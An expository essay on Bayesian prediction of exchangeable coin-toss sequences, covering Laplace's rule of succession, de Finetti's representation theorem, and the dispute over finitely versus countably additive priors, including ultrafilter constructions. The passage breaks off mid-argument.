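# Finitely and countably additive priors in Bayesian prediction of exchangeable sequences, and the reasons for requiring densities

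## Exchangeable observations, priors and two kinds of additivity

In Bayesian prediction, a forecaster assigns probabilities to everything she might observe, then conditions on what she has observed so far to predict the rest. In the standard example, she repeatedly tosses a coin of unknown bias, records 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and after each toss gives a probability for the next one.

Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the first answers in the eighteenth century, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) gave the theory its modern form around 1930. De Finetti also started a dispute about whether probabilities must add up over infinitely many separate possibilities, as most of modern probability theory assumes, or only over finitely many. The choice determines which opinions about the coin a forecaster may hold, but it is much less obvious whether it ever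 changes a forecast.

### Exchangeability is not independence

Suppose the forecaster thinks that the order of the tosses carries no information. Then she should give the strings 011, 101 and 110 the same probability, since each contains two heads and one tail (the example comes from Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*). A sequence is *exchangeable* when this holds throughout: for every n,

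P(X₁ = e₁, …, Xₙ = eₙ) = P(X₁ = f₁, …, Xₙ = fₙ)

whenever the string f₁…fₙ is a rearrangement of e₁…eₙ. Only the numbers of heads and tails matter. That is a strong restriction. A forecaster with no such symmetry needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to fix her probabilities for n tosses, and an exchangeable forecaster needs n. For ten tosses that is 1,023 numbers against 10.

Exchangeability describes the forecaster's information, not the mechanism of the coin. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with an urn of white and coloured balls. The mix of balls is fixed but unknown, and nobody picked it at random. The forecaster judges only that the order of the draws gives her no information.

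Tosses are independent when the probability of any string is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, so that earlier tosses don't change the probabilities of later ones. Independent tosses of one coin with a known bias are exchangeable, but exchangeable tosses need not be independent. Learning from past tosses requires dependence, because a forecaster who treats the tosses as independent gives toss 1,001 the same probability of heads after a thousand heads as after a thousand tails.

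Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives an extreme case of the opposite kind. Someone is convinced that a penny always falls heads or always falls tails, but has no idea which. Her probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2, the same as for a fair coin. Her probabilities are also exchangeable, since she gives probability 1/2 each to a string of all heads and a string of all tails, and 0 to every mixed string. After a single head, she is certain that every later toss will be heads.

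Less extreme forecasters update in the same direction, but more slowly. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, such as these coin tosses, a head never makes the next head less likely, and it makes the next head more likely unless the forecaster already regards the remaining tosses as independent. This need not hold for finite sequences. Draws without replacement from an urn of three white and three black balls are exchangeable, but a white ball on the first draw lowers the probability of white on the second from 1/2 to 2/5.

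### Seven heads in ten tosses

In practice hardly anyone writes down probabilities for strings directly. The usual route goes through a *chance parameter* θ, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the unknown probability of heads. Given θ, the tosses count as independent, each with probability θ of heads. The forecaster then spreads her own probability over the possible values of θ. (De Finetti's representation theorem is what justifies this detour for exchangeable sequences.)

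The *prior* is the probability distribution of θ before any data are seen. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data for each value of θ, which is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for a particular string of n tosses with k heads. The *posterior* is the distribution of θ given the data. Bayes's formula gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and dividing by the total, so that the result adds up to 1. The *posterior predictive distribution* gives the probabilities of future tosses given the past ones. The probability that the next toss is heads is the average of θ weighted by the posterior.

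Take the uniform prior, under which the probability that θ lies in an interval equals the length of the interval, and suppose ten tosses have produced seven heads in some particular order. The likelihood is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. To get the total, integrate it from 0 to 1, using the standard fact that the integral of θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!:

∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 7! 3!/11! = 1/1320.

So the posterior is the curve 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The probability of heads on the eleventh toss is the average of θ under that curve:

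∫ θ · 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 1320 · 8! 3!/12! = 1320/1980 = 8/12.

The forecast is the same if the forecaster learns only the number of heads and not their order. There are 120 strings with seven heads in ten tosses, so the factor 120 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

The same steps with k heads in n tosses give

P(heads next | k heads in n tosses) = (k + 1)/(n + 2),

which is Laplace's *rule of succession*. The answer 8/12 is a little below the observed frequency of 7/10, because the forecaster averages over all the values of θ that might have produced the data instead of plugging in the single best estimate. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record. With no data at all the rule gives 1/2. After n heads and no tails it gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 1 − 1/(n + 2) as *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) writes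 it, so the doubt that remains about the next toss is 1 in n + 2.

Laplace applied this to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, thinks this may be Laplace's most ridiculed statement. The arithmetic is correct, but the uniform prior and the assumption that days resemble draws from an urn are both doubtful.

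The rule respects exchangeability. For example, multiplying the probabilities toss by toss gives heads, tails, heads, heads a probability of 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4 · 3/5 = 1/20. For heads, heads, tails, heads the factors are different, 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 · 3/5, but the product is the same.

The uniform prior also implies that, before any tosses, every possible number of heads in the first n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). For ten tosses, that is 1/11 each. Poirier attributes the assumption in this form to Bayes, and it has the advantage of involving only observable quantities, without reference to θ.

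### The prior as a curve

Both distributions in the example have a *density*, which is, roughly, a curve over the values of θ. The area under the curve over an interval is the probability that θ lies in that interval. The uniform prior's density is a flat line at height 1, and the posterior's density after seven heads in ten tosses is a hump with its peak at 0.7.

Not every prior has a density. The owner of Savage's trick penny puts probability 1/2 on θ = 0 and 1/2 on θ = 1. No density can represent this prior, because the area under a curve at a single point is zero. A forecaster whose prior has a density therefore gives probability zero to every exact value of θ, including 1/2 for a perfectly fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one. Savage notes that if a set of values of θ has prior probability zero, no amount of evidence can raise that probability.

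This is noticeable in long forecasts. Under the uniform prior, if the first n tosses are all heads, the probability that the first N will all be heads is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After ten heads in a row, the probability of ten more is 11/21. The probability that every toss up to the 1,000th will be heads is only 11/1001, about 1 percent. With n fixed, the probability tends to zero as N grows. According to Zabell, this result led to a long line of complaints that probability theory cannot support a universal law. He replies that the uniform prior gives such a law probability zero before the first observation, so the observations' failure to raise that probability should not be surprising.

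### Finite and countable additivity

A probability is *finitely additive* if, whenever finitely many events are such that no two can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. It is *countably additive* if the same holds for every infinite sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … of such events:

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

Every countably additive probability is finitely additive. A probability that is finitely but not countably additive is called *merely* finitely additive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the step from finite to countable additivity as controversial.

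The two conditions coincide when there are finitely many possibilities. They can differ on a countable partition, which is an endless list of possibilities exactly one of which is true. Suppose somebody has written down a positive integer. The possibilities are that it is 1, that it is 2, and so on. A forecaster might assign them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, as countable additivity requires.

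A distribution that treats all the integers alike must give each one the same probability. If that probability were positive, however small, enough integers together would have a probability above 1, so it must be 0. Countable additivity would then make the probability of the whole set 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, when it has to be 1. A countably additive uniform distribution over the integers therefore does not exist. Finite additivity allows one, as *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity* (Bingham, 2010) explains. Every finite set of integers then has probability 0, while the set of all integers has probability 1. Such a distribution can still distinguish among infinite sets. For example, the even numbers can have probability 1/2, and the multiples of any positive integer m can have probability 1/m.

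It is strange that finite additivity allows an event of probability one to be divided into countably many pieces that all have probability zero, but de Finetti found countable additivity stranger. *On rereading Savage* (2021) quotes his objection that countable additivity forces him to give at least 99 percent of the probability to some finite set of the possibilities. If the positive integers have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven are enough. Someone who has no reason to favour small integers over large ones may well resent this requirement.

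### Finite strings and infinitary events

A *finite string event* is one that a fixed, finite number of tosses of the coin settles, such as "the first three tosses are heads, tails, heads". An *infinitary event* is one that no fixed number of tosses is sure to settle. "A head appears sooner or later" is infinitary because a head would confirm it but no finite run of tails would refute it. "The proportion of heads approaches a limit" is also infinitary, and no finite number of tosses can confirm or refute it.

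Ordinary forecasts need only the probabilities of finite strings. The 8/12 above, for example, is the probability of one string of eleven tosses (1/1980) divided by the probability of the ten-toss string it extends (1/1320). Zabell derives Laplace's rule from an urn with a finite number of balls, without using an infinite sequence.

If a probability is countably additive, its values on finite strings determine its values on infinitary events. Cifarelli and Regazzini (*De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, 1996) stress in their account of de Finetti's early papers that finite additivity alone is not enough for this.

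One forecaster assigns probability 1/2 to a coin having tails on both sides and 1/2 to its being fair. Her probability that the first head comes on toss 1 is 1/4, on toss 2 is 1/8, on toss 3 is 1/16, and so on. These events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to 1/2, so by countable additivity her probability that a head ever appears is 1/2.

A second forecaster assigns the same probability as she does to every finite string but accepts only finite additivity. For each m, his probability of a head within m tosses is 1/2 − 1/2ᵐ⁺¹. The event that a head ever comes includes all of these events, so its probability is at least 1/2, and finite additivity allows any value from 1/2 to 1. He can therefore consistently be certain that a head will come, while giving a probability below 1/2 to its coming within any fixed number of tosses, however large. The two forecasters will still agree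 about every next toss for as long as they watch the coin.

The second forecaster violates the axioms that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, which require countable additivity and underlie nearly all modern probability theory. Kolmogorov did not claim that experience compels this requirement. *On rereading Savage* quotes his admission that it is "almost impossible to elucidate" the axiom's empirical meaning. De Finetti had by then rejected the requirement, and Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti’s critique of countable additivity*, dates his change of mind to the second half of 1929. De Finetti's test for a set of probabilities was whether someone who used them as betting prices could avoid a sure loss on any finite collection of bets. That test implies finite additivity but not countable additivity. Leonard Savage, the American statistician who did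 most to bring these ideas to English-speaking readers, also left countable additivity out of his postulates. He was happy to use it as a special hypothesis where it applied, but wrote, "I know of no argument leading to the requirement of countable additivity."

This raises three questions. Does de Finetti's theorem, which derives a prior over θ from an exchangeable sequence, need countable additivity? Do forecasters with merely finitely additive priors ever predict differently from those with countably additive ones, and if so, about which events and after what data? Many statisticians work only with priors that have a density, so what does this requirement add to countable additivity, and which reasonable opinions about a coin does it rule out?

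## De Finetti's representation theorem and what it assumes

The coin example used the chance parameter θ for convenience. A forecaster can judge the tosses exchangeable without taking a view about an unknown bias, and she may doubt that coins have one. De Finetti proved in 1931 that she must still forecast as if the coin had an unknown bias.

Take an infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s. Then there is exactly one countably additive probability μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every string of n tosses with k heads,

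P(string) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

The integral averages θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over θ, weighted by μ, and is defined whether or not μ has a density. The measure μ, called the *mixing measure*, serves as the prior, but the forecaster doesn't have to choose it, because her probabilities for strings already determine it. Conversely, every mixing measure produces an exchangeable sequence, because the integral depends only on n and k.

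Bayes's formula comes along for free. Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, derives it as a corollary by dividing the probability of a longer string by that of the string it extends:

P(heads next | k heads in n tosses) = ∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ) / ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ),

provided that the denominator is not zero. This is the average of θ under the posterior, as in the calculation with seven heads in ten tosses.

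### An urn that grows

Heath and Sudderth gave a short proof in 1976, and *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) reproduces it with explicit error bounds. The proof starts with a finite number of tosses, N, much larger than the length n of the string.

Suppose someone tells the forecaster that exactly j of the N tosses will be heads. By exchangeability, every arrangement of those j heads is equally probable. For her, the first n tosses are then like n draws, without replacement, from an urn with j white balls and N − j black ones. The probability of a particular string with k heads is

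h(j) = [j(j − 1)…(j − k + 1)] · [(N − j)(N − j − 1)…(N − j − (n − k) + 1)] / [N(N − 1)…(N − n + 1)].

In fact nobody tells her j, so she averages over its possible values:

P(string) = P(0 heads in N) h(0) + P(1 head in N) h(1) + … + P(N heads in N) h(N).

This equation is exact for every N from n upwards, and its left side does not depend on N.

If she put each ball back after drawing it, the probability of the string would be θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ with θ = j/N. Putting balls back makes a difference only if she draws the same ball twice. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of draws has probability 1/N of hitting the same ball, so the probabilities with and without replacement differ by at most n(n − 1)/(2N). For fixed n, this bound shrinks to zero as the urn grows. For example, if half the balls are white, the probability of drawing two white balls in a row is 1/4 with replacement. Without replacement it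 is 1/5 for an urn of six balls, and 49/198, or about 0.2475, for an urn of a hundred.

So for large N, the forecaster's probability for the string is nearly the average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over her distribution for the proportion of heads in N tosses. These distributions all lie on the interval from 0 to 1, so no probability can be lost at infinity as N grows. Helly's selection theorem then guarantees that some subsequence of them converges to a distribution μ, in the sense that the average of every continuous function converges to its average under μ. This applies to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is continuous. The string's probability does not depend on N, so it must equal the average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ under μ.

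The prior μ is unique. For a string of n heads, the formula gives ∫ θⁿ dμ(θ) = P(n heads in a row), so the forecaster's probabilities for runs of heads are the *moments* of μ. The moments of a probability on a bounded interval determine it, so different subsequences cannot lead to different priors.

Laplace's forecaster considers every number of heads in N tosses equally probable, so her distribution for the proportion of heads puts equal weights on 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. As N grows, these points fill the interval evenly, and the limit is the uniform prior. Bayes's assumption about the number of heads is equivalent to Laplace's assumption about θ.

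### Reading the prior off runs of heads

Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, reaches the same result through the moments directly. Write pₖ for the probability that the first k tosses are all heads, and consider the average of the squared proportion of heads in N tosses. Multiplying out the square gives N terms in which a toss meets itself and N(N − 1) terms in which two different tosses meet. The average is therefore

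p₁/N + (1 − 1/N) p₂,

which tends to p₂. For the k-th power, the share of terms in which some toss appears twice also shrinks to nothing, leaving pₖ. The numbers p₁, p₂, p₃, … are thus the limits of the moments of the observed proportion, and convergence of the moments is enough for convergence to a distribution μ.

Four of the opinions about a coin that have come up so far look like this:

| Opinion | Probability of n heads in a row (n ≥ 1) | Mixing measure |
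|---|---|---|
| The coin is certainly fair | 1/2ⁿ | all on θ = 1/2 |
| It is fair or has two tails, with probability 1/2 each | 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | half on θ = 1/2, half on θ = 0 |
| It always falls heads or always falls tails, with probability 1/2 each | 1/2 | half on θ = 1, half on θ = 0 |
| Every number of heads is equally probable | 1/(n + 1) | uniform |

The middle column also determines the probabilities of mixed strings. For example, the string heads, heads, tails has probability p₂ − p₃, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 in the last row.

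The moments also show why the sequence has to be infinite. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so any mixture of coins has p₂ ≥ p₁². So in an infinite exchangeable sequence, one head never makes the next less likely. For the urn of three white and three black balls, p₂ is 1/5 and p₁² is 1/4, which means no mixing measure can represent the draws. The six draws are exchangeable, but they cannot be extended to a longer exchangeable sequence.

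De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2009), in *Exchangeable lower previsions*, prove that any N exchangeable observations with finitely many possible values behave exactly like draws without replacement from an urn of N balls whose composition is unknown. The coin representation holds approximately when the observations are a small part of a longer exchangeable sequence. Diaconis and Freedman's *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) shows that the distance between the first k of n observations and the nearest mixture of independent ones is at most 2ck/n, where c is the number of possible outcomes. A forecaster can therefore use the theorem without believing in infinite sequences of tosses. If she regards 10 tosses as the start of 10,000 exchangeable ones, her probabilities for those 10 are within 0.004 of what some prior over θ would give.

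### Where additivity comes in

The urn argument never requires the forecaster to add infinitely many probabilities. The sum over j has N + 1 terms, and the bound on repeated draws follows from counting. Helly's theorem is about sequences of distributions on an interval, and it holds whatever she thinks about infinitary events. The mixing measure is countably additive only because the proof presents the limit as a distribution function, which mathematicians routinely interpret as a countably additive measure.

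On finite string events she could not violate countable additivity even if she tried. A violation would need a finite string event A that is the union of infinitely many disjoint finite string events A₁, A₂, A₃, …, none of them empty, and there is no such A. To see why, suppose there were. For every m, some sequence in A lies outside A₁, …, Aₘ, because Aₘ₊₁ is not empty. Choose a first toss, heads or tails, with which such sequences can begin for every m. At least one of the two must work, because if heads failed from some m onwards and tails failed from some m onwards, no sequences would be left. Choose a second toss in the same way, then a third, and so on forever. Finitely many tosses settle each of the events, so the infinite sequence built up in this way belongs to A but to none of the pieces, which contradicts the assumption that the pieces make up A. (Mathematicians call the property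 behind this argument *compactness*.)

The union of the events "the first head comes on toss 1", "the first head comes on toss 2" and so on is the event that a head eventually appears. That union depends on infinitely many tosses, so these events are not a counterexample.

Since the probability is countably additive on the finite strings, a standard extension theorem gives exactly one countably additive probability on all the events that finite strings generate, including those that depend on infinitely many tosses. So every finitely additive exchangeable forecaster agrees with exactly one countably additive forecaster on the probabilities of all finite strings. The countably additive forecaster's prior, μ, is the *countably additive counterpart* of whatever prior the finitely additive forecaster holds. If the tosses seen so far had positive probability, the two forecasters make identical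 forecasts about any finite number of further tosses.

This depends on each toss having finitely many outcomes. Dubins and Freedman (1979), in *Exchangeable Processes Need Not Be Mixtures of Independent, Identically Distributed Random Variables*, mention a simple case where it fails. If every interval of rational numbers between 0 and 1 has probability equal to its length, then each single rational has probability zero, but the countably many rationals together have probability 1. Dubins and Freedman also construct an exchangeable sequence, with values in a peculiar subset of the unit interval, for which the probabilities of all finite stretches are countably additive and consistent with one another, but no countably additive probability covers the whole sequence.

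For coins, the string probabilities don't fully determine the prior. De Cooman and colleagues make this precise with a proof that uses only finite additivity. Given θ, the probability of k heads in n tosses is a polynomial in θ, and every polynomial is a weighted sum of polynomials of this form. The forecaster's string probabilities therefore fix the average of every polynomial in θ. They also fix the average of every continuous function, since polynomials approximate any continuous function on the interval arbitrarily closely. But the function that equals 1 at θ = 1/2 and 0 everywhere else is discontinuous, and its average is the prior probability that the coin is exactly fair. Under finite additivity alone, the string probabilities don't determine that number. De Cooman (2011), in *Exchangeability*, notes that there is one countably additive way to extend the averages to discontinuous functions,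 and that there are also finitely additive ways. He thinks de Finetti would have liked this version of the theorem, partly because it refers only to events that finitely many observations settle. That seems right, and this version also most clearly separates what the forecaster has to accept from what mathematicians usually add.

### Frequencies that never settle

Textbooks usually add to the theorem that the proportion of heads converges with probability 1 and that θ is its limit. The Imperial College London notes define θ this way, which is attractive because it makes the prior an opinion about something in the world. But convergence depends on the whole infinite sequence, and Dubins and Freedman proved that it can have probability zero under a finitely additive exchangeable distribution.

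Their construction is easiest to follow on a particular sequence, such as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The proportion of heads is exactly 1/3 at the end of each block of tails, after 3, 15, 63, … tosses. At the end of each block of heads it is 1, then 5/7, then 21/31, approaching 2/3, so the proportion oscillates forever.

This sequence is far from exchangeable, but we can construct an exchangeable probability from it by averaging over rearrangements. For each N = 3, 15, 63, …, we give every rearrangement of the first N tosses the same probability and leave the later tosses in place. The first few tosses are then distributed like draws without replacement from an urn that is one-third heads. As N grows, the probability of a given string of n tosses with k heads approaches (1/3)ᵏ(2/3)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, its probability for a coin with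 θ = 1/3. For events that depend on infinitely many tosses, the averages need not converge, but we can still assign limits to all of them at once in a way that preserves finite additivity, much as for a uniform distribution over the integers. The resulting probability is exchangeable and defined for all events.

Rearranging finitely many tosses cannot make the proportion of heads converge if it did not converge before. Every rearranged sequence still swings between 1/3 and 2/3, so the averaged probability of convergence is zero at every stage and in the limit. Dubins and Freedman generalize this construction by starting from any probability that rules out convergence and averaging over all finite rearrangements together, using a finitely additive uniform distribution.

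The resulting law is not a mixture of ordinary coin-tossing laws, in which the tosses are independent and the probabilities are countably additive. Under each ordinary law, the relative frequency of heads converges with probability 1, by the strong law of large numbers. The same is true of any mixture of these laws, even if the mixing prior is only finitely additive.

Dubins and Freedman also describe a variant that averages over ways of changing finitely many outcomes from heads to tails or from tails to heads. Under the resulting law, all 2ⁿ strings of length n have the same probability, as for a fair coin, yet the limiting frequency still exists with probability zero. Like anyone who thinks the coin is fair, a forecaster with these opinions gives more than 99.99 percent probability to a proportion of heads between 0.498 and 0.502 after a million tosses. This doesn't contradict his certainty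 that the proportion will never converge, because for every fixed number of tosses he expects the large swings to come later.

I would not call this a sensible opinion about a coin, but it is consistent, and no finite record of tosses could count against it without counting equally against the fair coin. A weaker link between θ and frequencies still holds for every finitely additive forecaster. De Cooman and colleagues prove that her distribution for the proportion of heads in n tosses approaches μ as n grows, in the sense that the average of every continuous function of that proportion converges to its average under μ. So μ can always represent her expectations about long finite runs, but it does not determine her opinion about whether an infinite run has a limiting frequency.

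### When the mixture covers every event

Many finitely additive forecasters do think of their tosses as a mixture of ordinary coins, for infinitary events as well as for strings. Their position is quite different. Let ν be a prior over θ, possibly only finitely additive, and suppose that for every event A, finite or infinitary,

P(A) = ∫ P_θ(A) dν(θ),

where P_θ is the countably additive law of independent tosses with probability θ of heads. Dubins and Freedman prove that P then determines ν, and that P is countably additive exactly when ν is.

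Under P_θ, the limiting frequency equals θ with probability 1. Under the mixture, the probability that it falls in a set F is therefore ν(F), so the forecaster's probabilities for these infinitary events completely determine her prior. If ν is not countably additive over some sequence of sets of θ, then P is not countably additive over the corresponding events about the limiting frequency.

Two priors can therefore give every finite string the same probability and still disagree about infinitary events. Suppose that ν gives probability 1 to every open interval around 1/2 but probability 0 to 1/2 itself. This is called *adherent mass*, and it is possible only without countable additivity. A forecaster with prior ν gives every string the same probability as someone certain that the coin is fair. She is certain that the limiting frequency exists and is not 1/2, yet for each positive ε she is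 also certain that it differs from 1/2 by less than ε.

### Outcomes other than heads and tails

With more complicated observations, θ has to become a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, and the mixing measure becomes a probability over such distributions. Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, proved this version of the theorem for outcomes in any compact Hausdorff space, a broad class that includes finite sets and closed, bounded intervals. They also proved a finitely additive version that does not restrict the outcome space. On events settled by finitely many observations, every finitely additive exchangeable probability is a mixture of laws of independent observations, and the mixing measure is countably additive and unique. The component distributions, however, may be only finitely additive. This makes no difference for a coin, because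 any finitely additive distribution over two outcomes is also countably additive. For observations that are positive integers, one of the components might be a uniform distribution over all the positive integers, which is not countably additive.

Hewitt and Savage asked whether the countably additive theorem holds for outcomes of every kind. Dubins and Freedman answered no, using an example in which p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and is the same for all observations. Each observation is a number whose binary digits are independent tosses of a coin with bias p. A single observation is therefore enough to determine p, which is the limiting frequency of 1s among its digits.

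So far the theorem holds, with p as the parameter. Dubins and Freedman then restrict the outcomes to a set S. For each p, S contains at most countably many numbers whose digits have limiting frequency p, but it is large enough that the sequences drawn from it meet every event of positive probability, so the exchangeable law carries over to S. If the law on S were a mixture, its components would have to be the distributions for the different values of p. But except when p = 0 or p = 1, each of these gives probability zero to any countable set, including the set of numbers in S with limiting frequency p, so it cannot be a distribution on S.

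A merely finitely additive prior does not help here, because the law on S is countably additive, and by the result about mixtures over all events its prior would have to be countably additive too. For events that depend on only finitely many observations, however, Dubins and Freedman cite a theorem that every countably additive exchangeable law, on any space of outcomes, has a representation with a finitely additive mixing measure, which may not be unique.

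The example needs a set that nobody would meet in practice, and later work has limited where such failures can occur. In *Generalizing the de Finetti--Hewitt--Savage theorem*, Alam (2020) proved the theorem for every Hausdorff space, provided that the common distribution of the observations is Radon, which means roughly that compact sets approximate its probabilities from within. The countably additive theorem holds for coins and ordinary numerical data.

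### Starting from the predictions

De Finetti's theorem allows a forecaster to choose a prior and derive her predictions from it. She could also specify her predictions directly, giving a probability of heads for the first toss, then one for the second toss after each possible first result, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive results in a string gives the probability of the string. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, any such rule belongs to exactly one countably additive law for the whole sequence. *A Probabilistic View on Predictive Constructions for Bayesian Learning* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2025) takes this theorem as the foundation of the direct approach.

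Most rules do not give an exchangeable sequence. Fortini and Petrone state two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient. The prediction after n observations must not depend on their order, and, given any past, the next two observations must be interchangeable. For a coin, write p(n, k) for the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses. The existence of such a function takes care of the condition on past order. The condition on the next two tosses is that heads-then-tails be as probable as tails-then-heads:

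p(n, k) · [1 − p(n + 1, k + 1)] = [1 − p(n, k)] · p(n + 1, k).

Laplace's rule passes. Both sides equal (k + 1)(n − k + 1)/[(n + 2)(n + 3)].

It is easy to write down a plausible rule that fails. Suppose a forecaster wants to respond more strongly to the majority, so she adds one to each count, squares both, and takes heads' share of the total:

p(n, k) = (k + 1)² / [(k + 1)² + (n − k + 1)²].

Her rule depends only on the counts of past heads and tails and treats the two alike, but the probability she gives a whole sequence still depends on its order. Heads, heads, tails gets probability 1/2 · 4/5 · 1/10 = 0.04, while heads, tails, heads gets 1/2 · 1/5 · 1/2 = 0.05.

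In a *Pólya urn*, one draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Starting with one white and one black ball gives Laplace's rule. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1987) showed in *Exchangeable Urn Processes* that, within a generalised class of urn models, only Pólya's scheme gives exchangeable draws, apart from the trivial cases of independent draws with a fixed probability and draws that all have the same colour. According to Fortini and Petrone, Diaconis and Ylvisaker showed that if the tosses are exchangeable and the prediction is a linear function of the observed proportion of heads for every n, then the prior belongs to the Beta family. Beta densities are proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ for positive a and b, and a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior.

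Berti and colleagues favour choosing rules directly when prediction is the goal, because the forecaster then assigns probabilities only to things she can observe. They concede that finding a good rule may be as hard as finding a good prior, and that the conditions for exchangeability are difficult to check in real problems. So they also consider a weaker requirement, that all future observations have the same distribution given the past. For a coin, today's prediction must then equal the average of tomorrow's possible predictions. A rule that moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome satisfies this requirement. If the forecast starts at 1/2 and moves halfway each time, heads, heads, tails has probability 3/64 and tails, heads, heads has probability 5/64, so the tosses are not exchangeable. To get exchangeability back, one has to add *stationarity*, which requires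 the probabilities for any stretch of tosses to be the same wherever in the sequence it begins.

Berti and colleagues point out that a predictive rule fixes the prior uniquely if it makes the tosses exchangeable. Someone who chooses such a rule therefore has a prior too. The uniqueness assumes countable additivity, because the rule determines only the probabilities of finite strings. Anyone who adopts Laplace's rule thereby adopts the uniform distribution as her mixing measure, but if she accepts only finite additivity, she can still doubt that the frequency of heads has a limit.

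## Priors that are finitely but not countably additive

A forecaster who requires only finite additivity can hold a prior on θ that is not countably additive. The usual way to build such a prior is to start with a lottery in which every positive integer has the same chance, then assign a value of θ to each integer.

### A lottery with infinitely many tickets

In a fair lottery with N tickets, the probability that the winning number belongs to a set S is the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to S. We can extend the lottery to all positive integers by taking the limit of this share as N grows. The limits match the finitely additive uniform distribution introduced earlier, with 1/2 for the even numbers, 0 for every single ticket and 1 for all the tickets together. The limit of a sum of two sequences is the sum of their limits, so these probabilities are finitely additive wherever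 the limits exist.

For some sets, the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set has no limit as N grows. *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* (Lauwers, 2010) gives the example of the numbers whose first digit is 1. Their share is 1/9 at N = 9, 99 and 999, but 11/19 at N = 19 and 111/199 at N = 199. These peaks approach 5/9, so the share keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. Leaving such sets without a probability doesn't work well, because two sets whose shares have limits can overlap in a set whose share has none. For example, the set containing the even numbers that start with 1 and the odd numbers that don't has a limiting share of 1/2, and so does the set of even numbers. Their overlap is the even numbers that start with 1, whose share swings between about 1/18 and 5/18.

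A *free ultrafilter* fills these gaps. It classifies every set of positive integers as large or small, according to four rules:

- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The overlap of two large sets is large.
- No finite set is large.

Given such a classification, every sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a *generalised limit*. We find it by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. At each step we keep the lower half if the sequence lies in it for a large set of N, and the upper half otherwise. The intervals we keep shrink to a single number, which is the generalised limit. If the sequence has an ordinary limit, the generalised limit equals it, because the sequence is close to its limit for all but finitely many N.

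The generalised limit of the sum of two sequences is also the sum of their generalised limits. This holds because the overlap of two large sets is large, so both sequences are close to their generalised limits on a large set of values of N. This gives finite additivity. The argument doesn't extend to infinitely many sequences, because infinitely many large sets can have an empty overlap. For example, the set of whole numbers from n upwards is large for every n, but no number belongs to all of these sets. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, identify this as the gap between finite and countable additivity.

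The probability that the first digit is 1 depends on the ultrafilter. It is 1/9 if the ultrafilter contains the set {9, 99, 999, …} and 5/9 if the ultrafilter contains {19, 199, 1999, …}. Other ultrafilters give the values in between.

All these lotteries are fair in a strong sense. Bingham reports a comparison by Schirokauer and Kadane of three conditions for a uniform distribution over the integers. The first requires the distribution to agree with every limiting share that exists, the second requires a set to keep the same probability when 1 is added to each of its members, and the third requires each remainder on division by m to have probability 1/m. Each condition implies the next, but not conversely. The ultrafilter lotteries satisfy all three.

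### The axiom of choice

The *Hahn–Banach theorem* also gives generalised limits. Taking the limit is a linear operation on convergent sequences, and the theorem extends it to all bounded sequences. The extension is still linear, and it gives each sequence a value between the lowest and highest numbers that the sequence keeps returning close to. Like the usual proof that free ultrafilters exist, the proof shows that an extension exists without describing one. Both proofs use forms of the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them.

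Lauwers proves that no construction can avoid this. Suppose μ is a finitely additive probability on the positive integers that gives each integer probability 0. For any infinite set A with members n₀ < n₁ < n₂ < …, colour the integers in alternating blocks, with n₀ to n₁ − 1 red, n₁ to n₂ − 1 blue, and so on. Let 𝒮 be the collection of sets A for which the red numbers have probability above 1/2.

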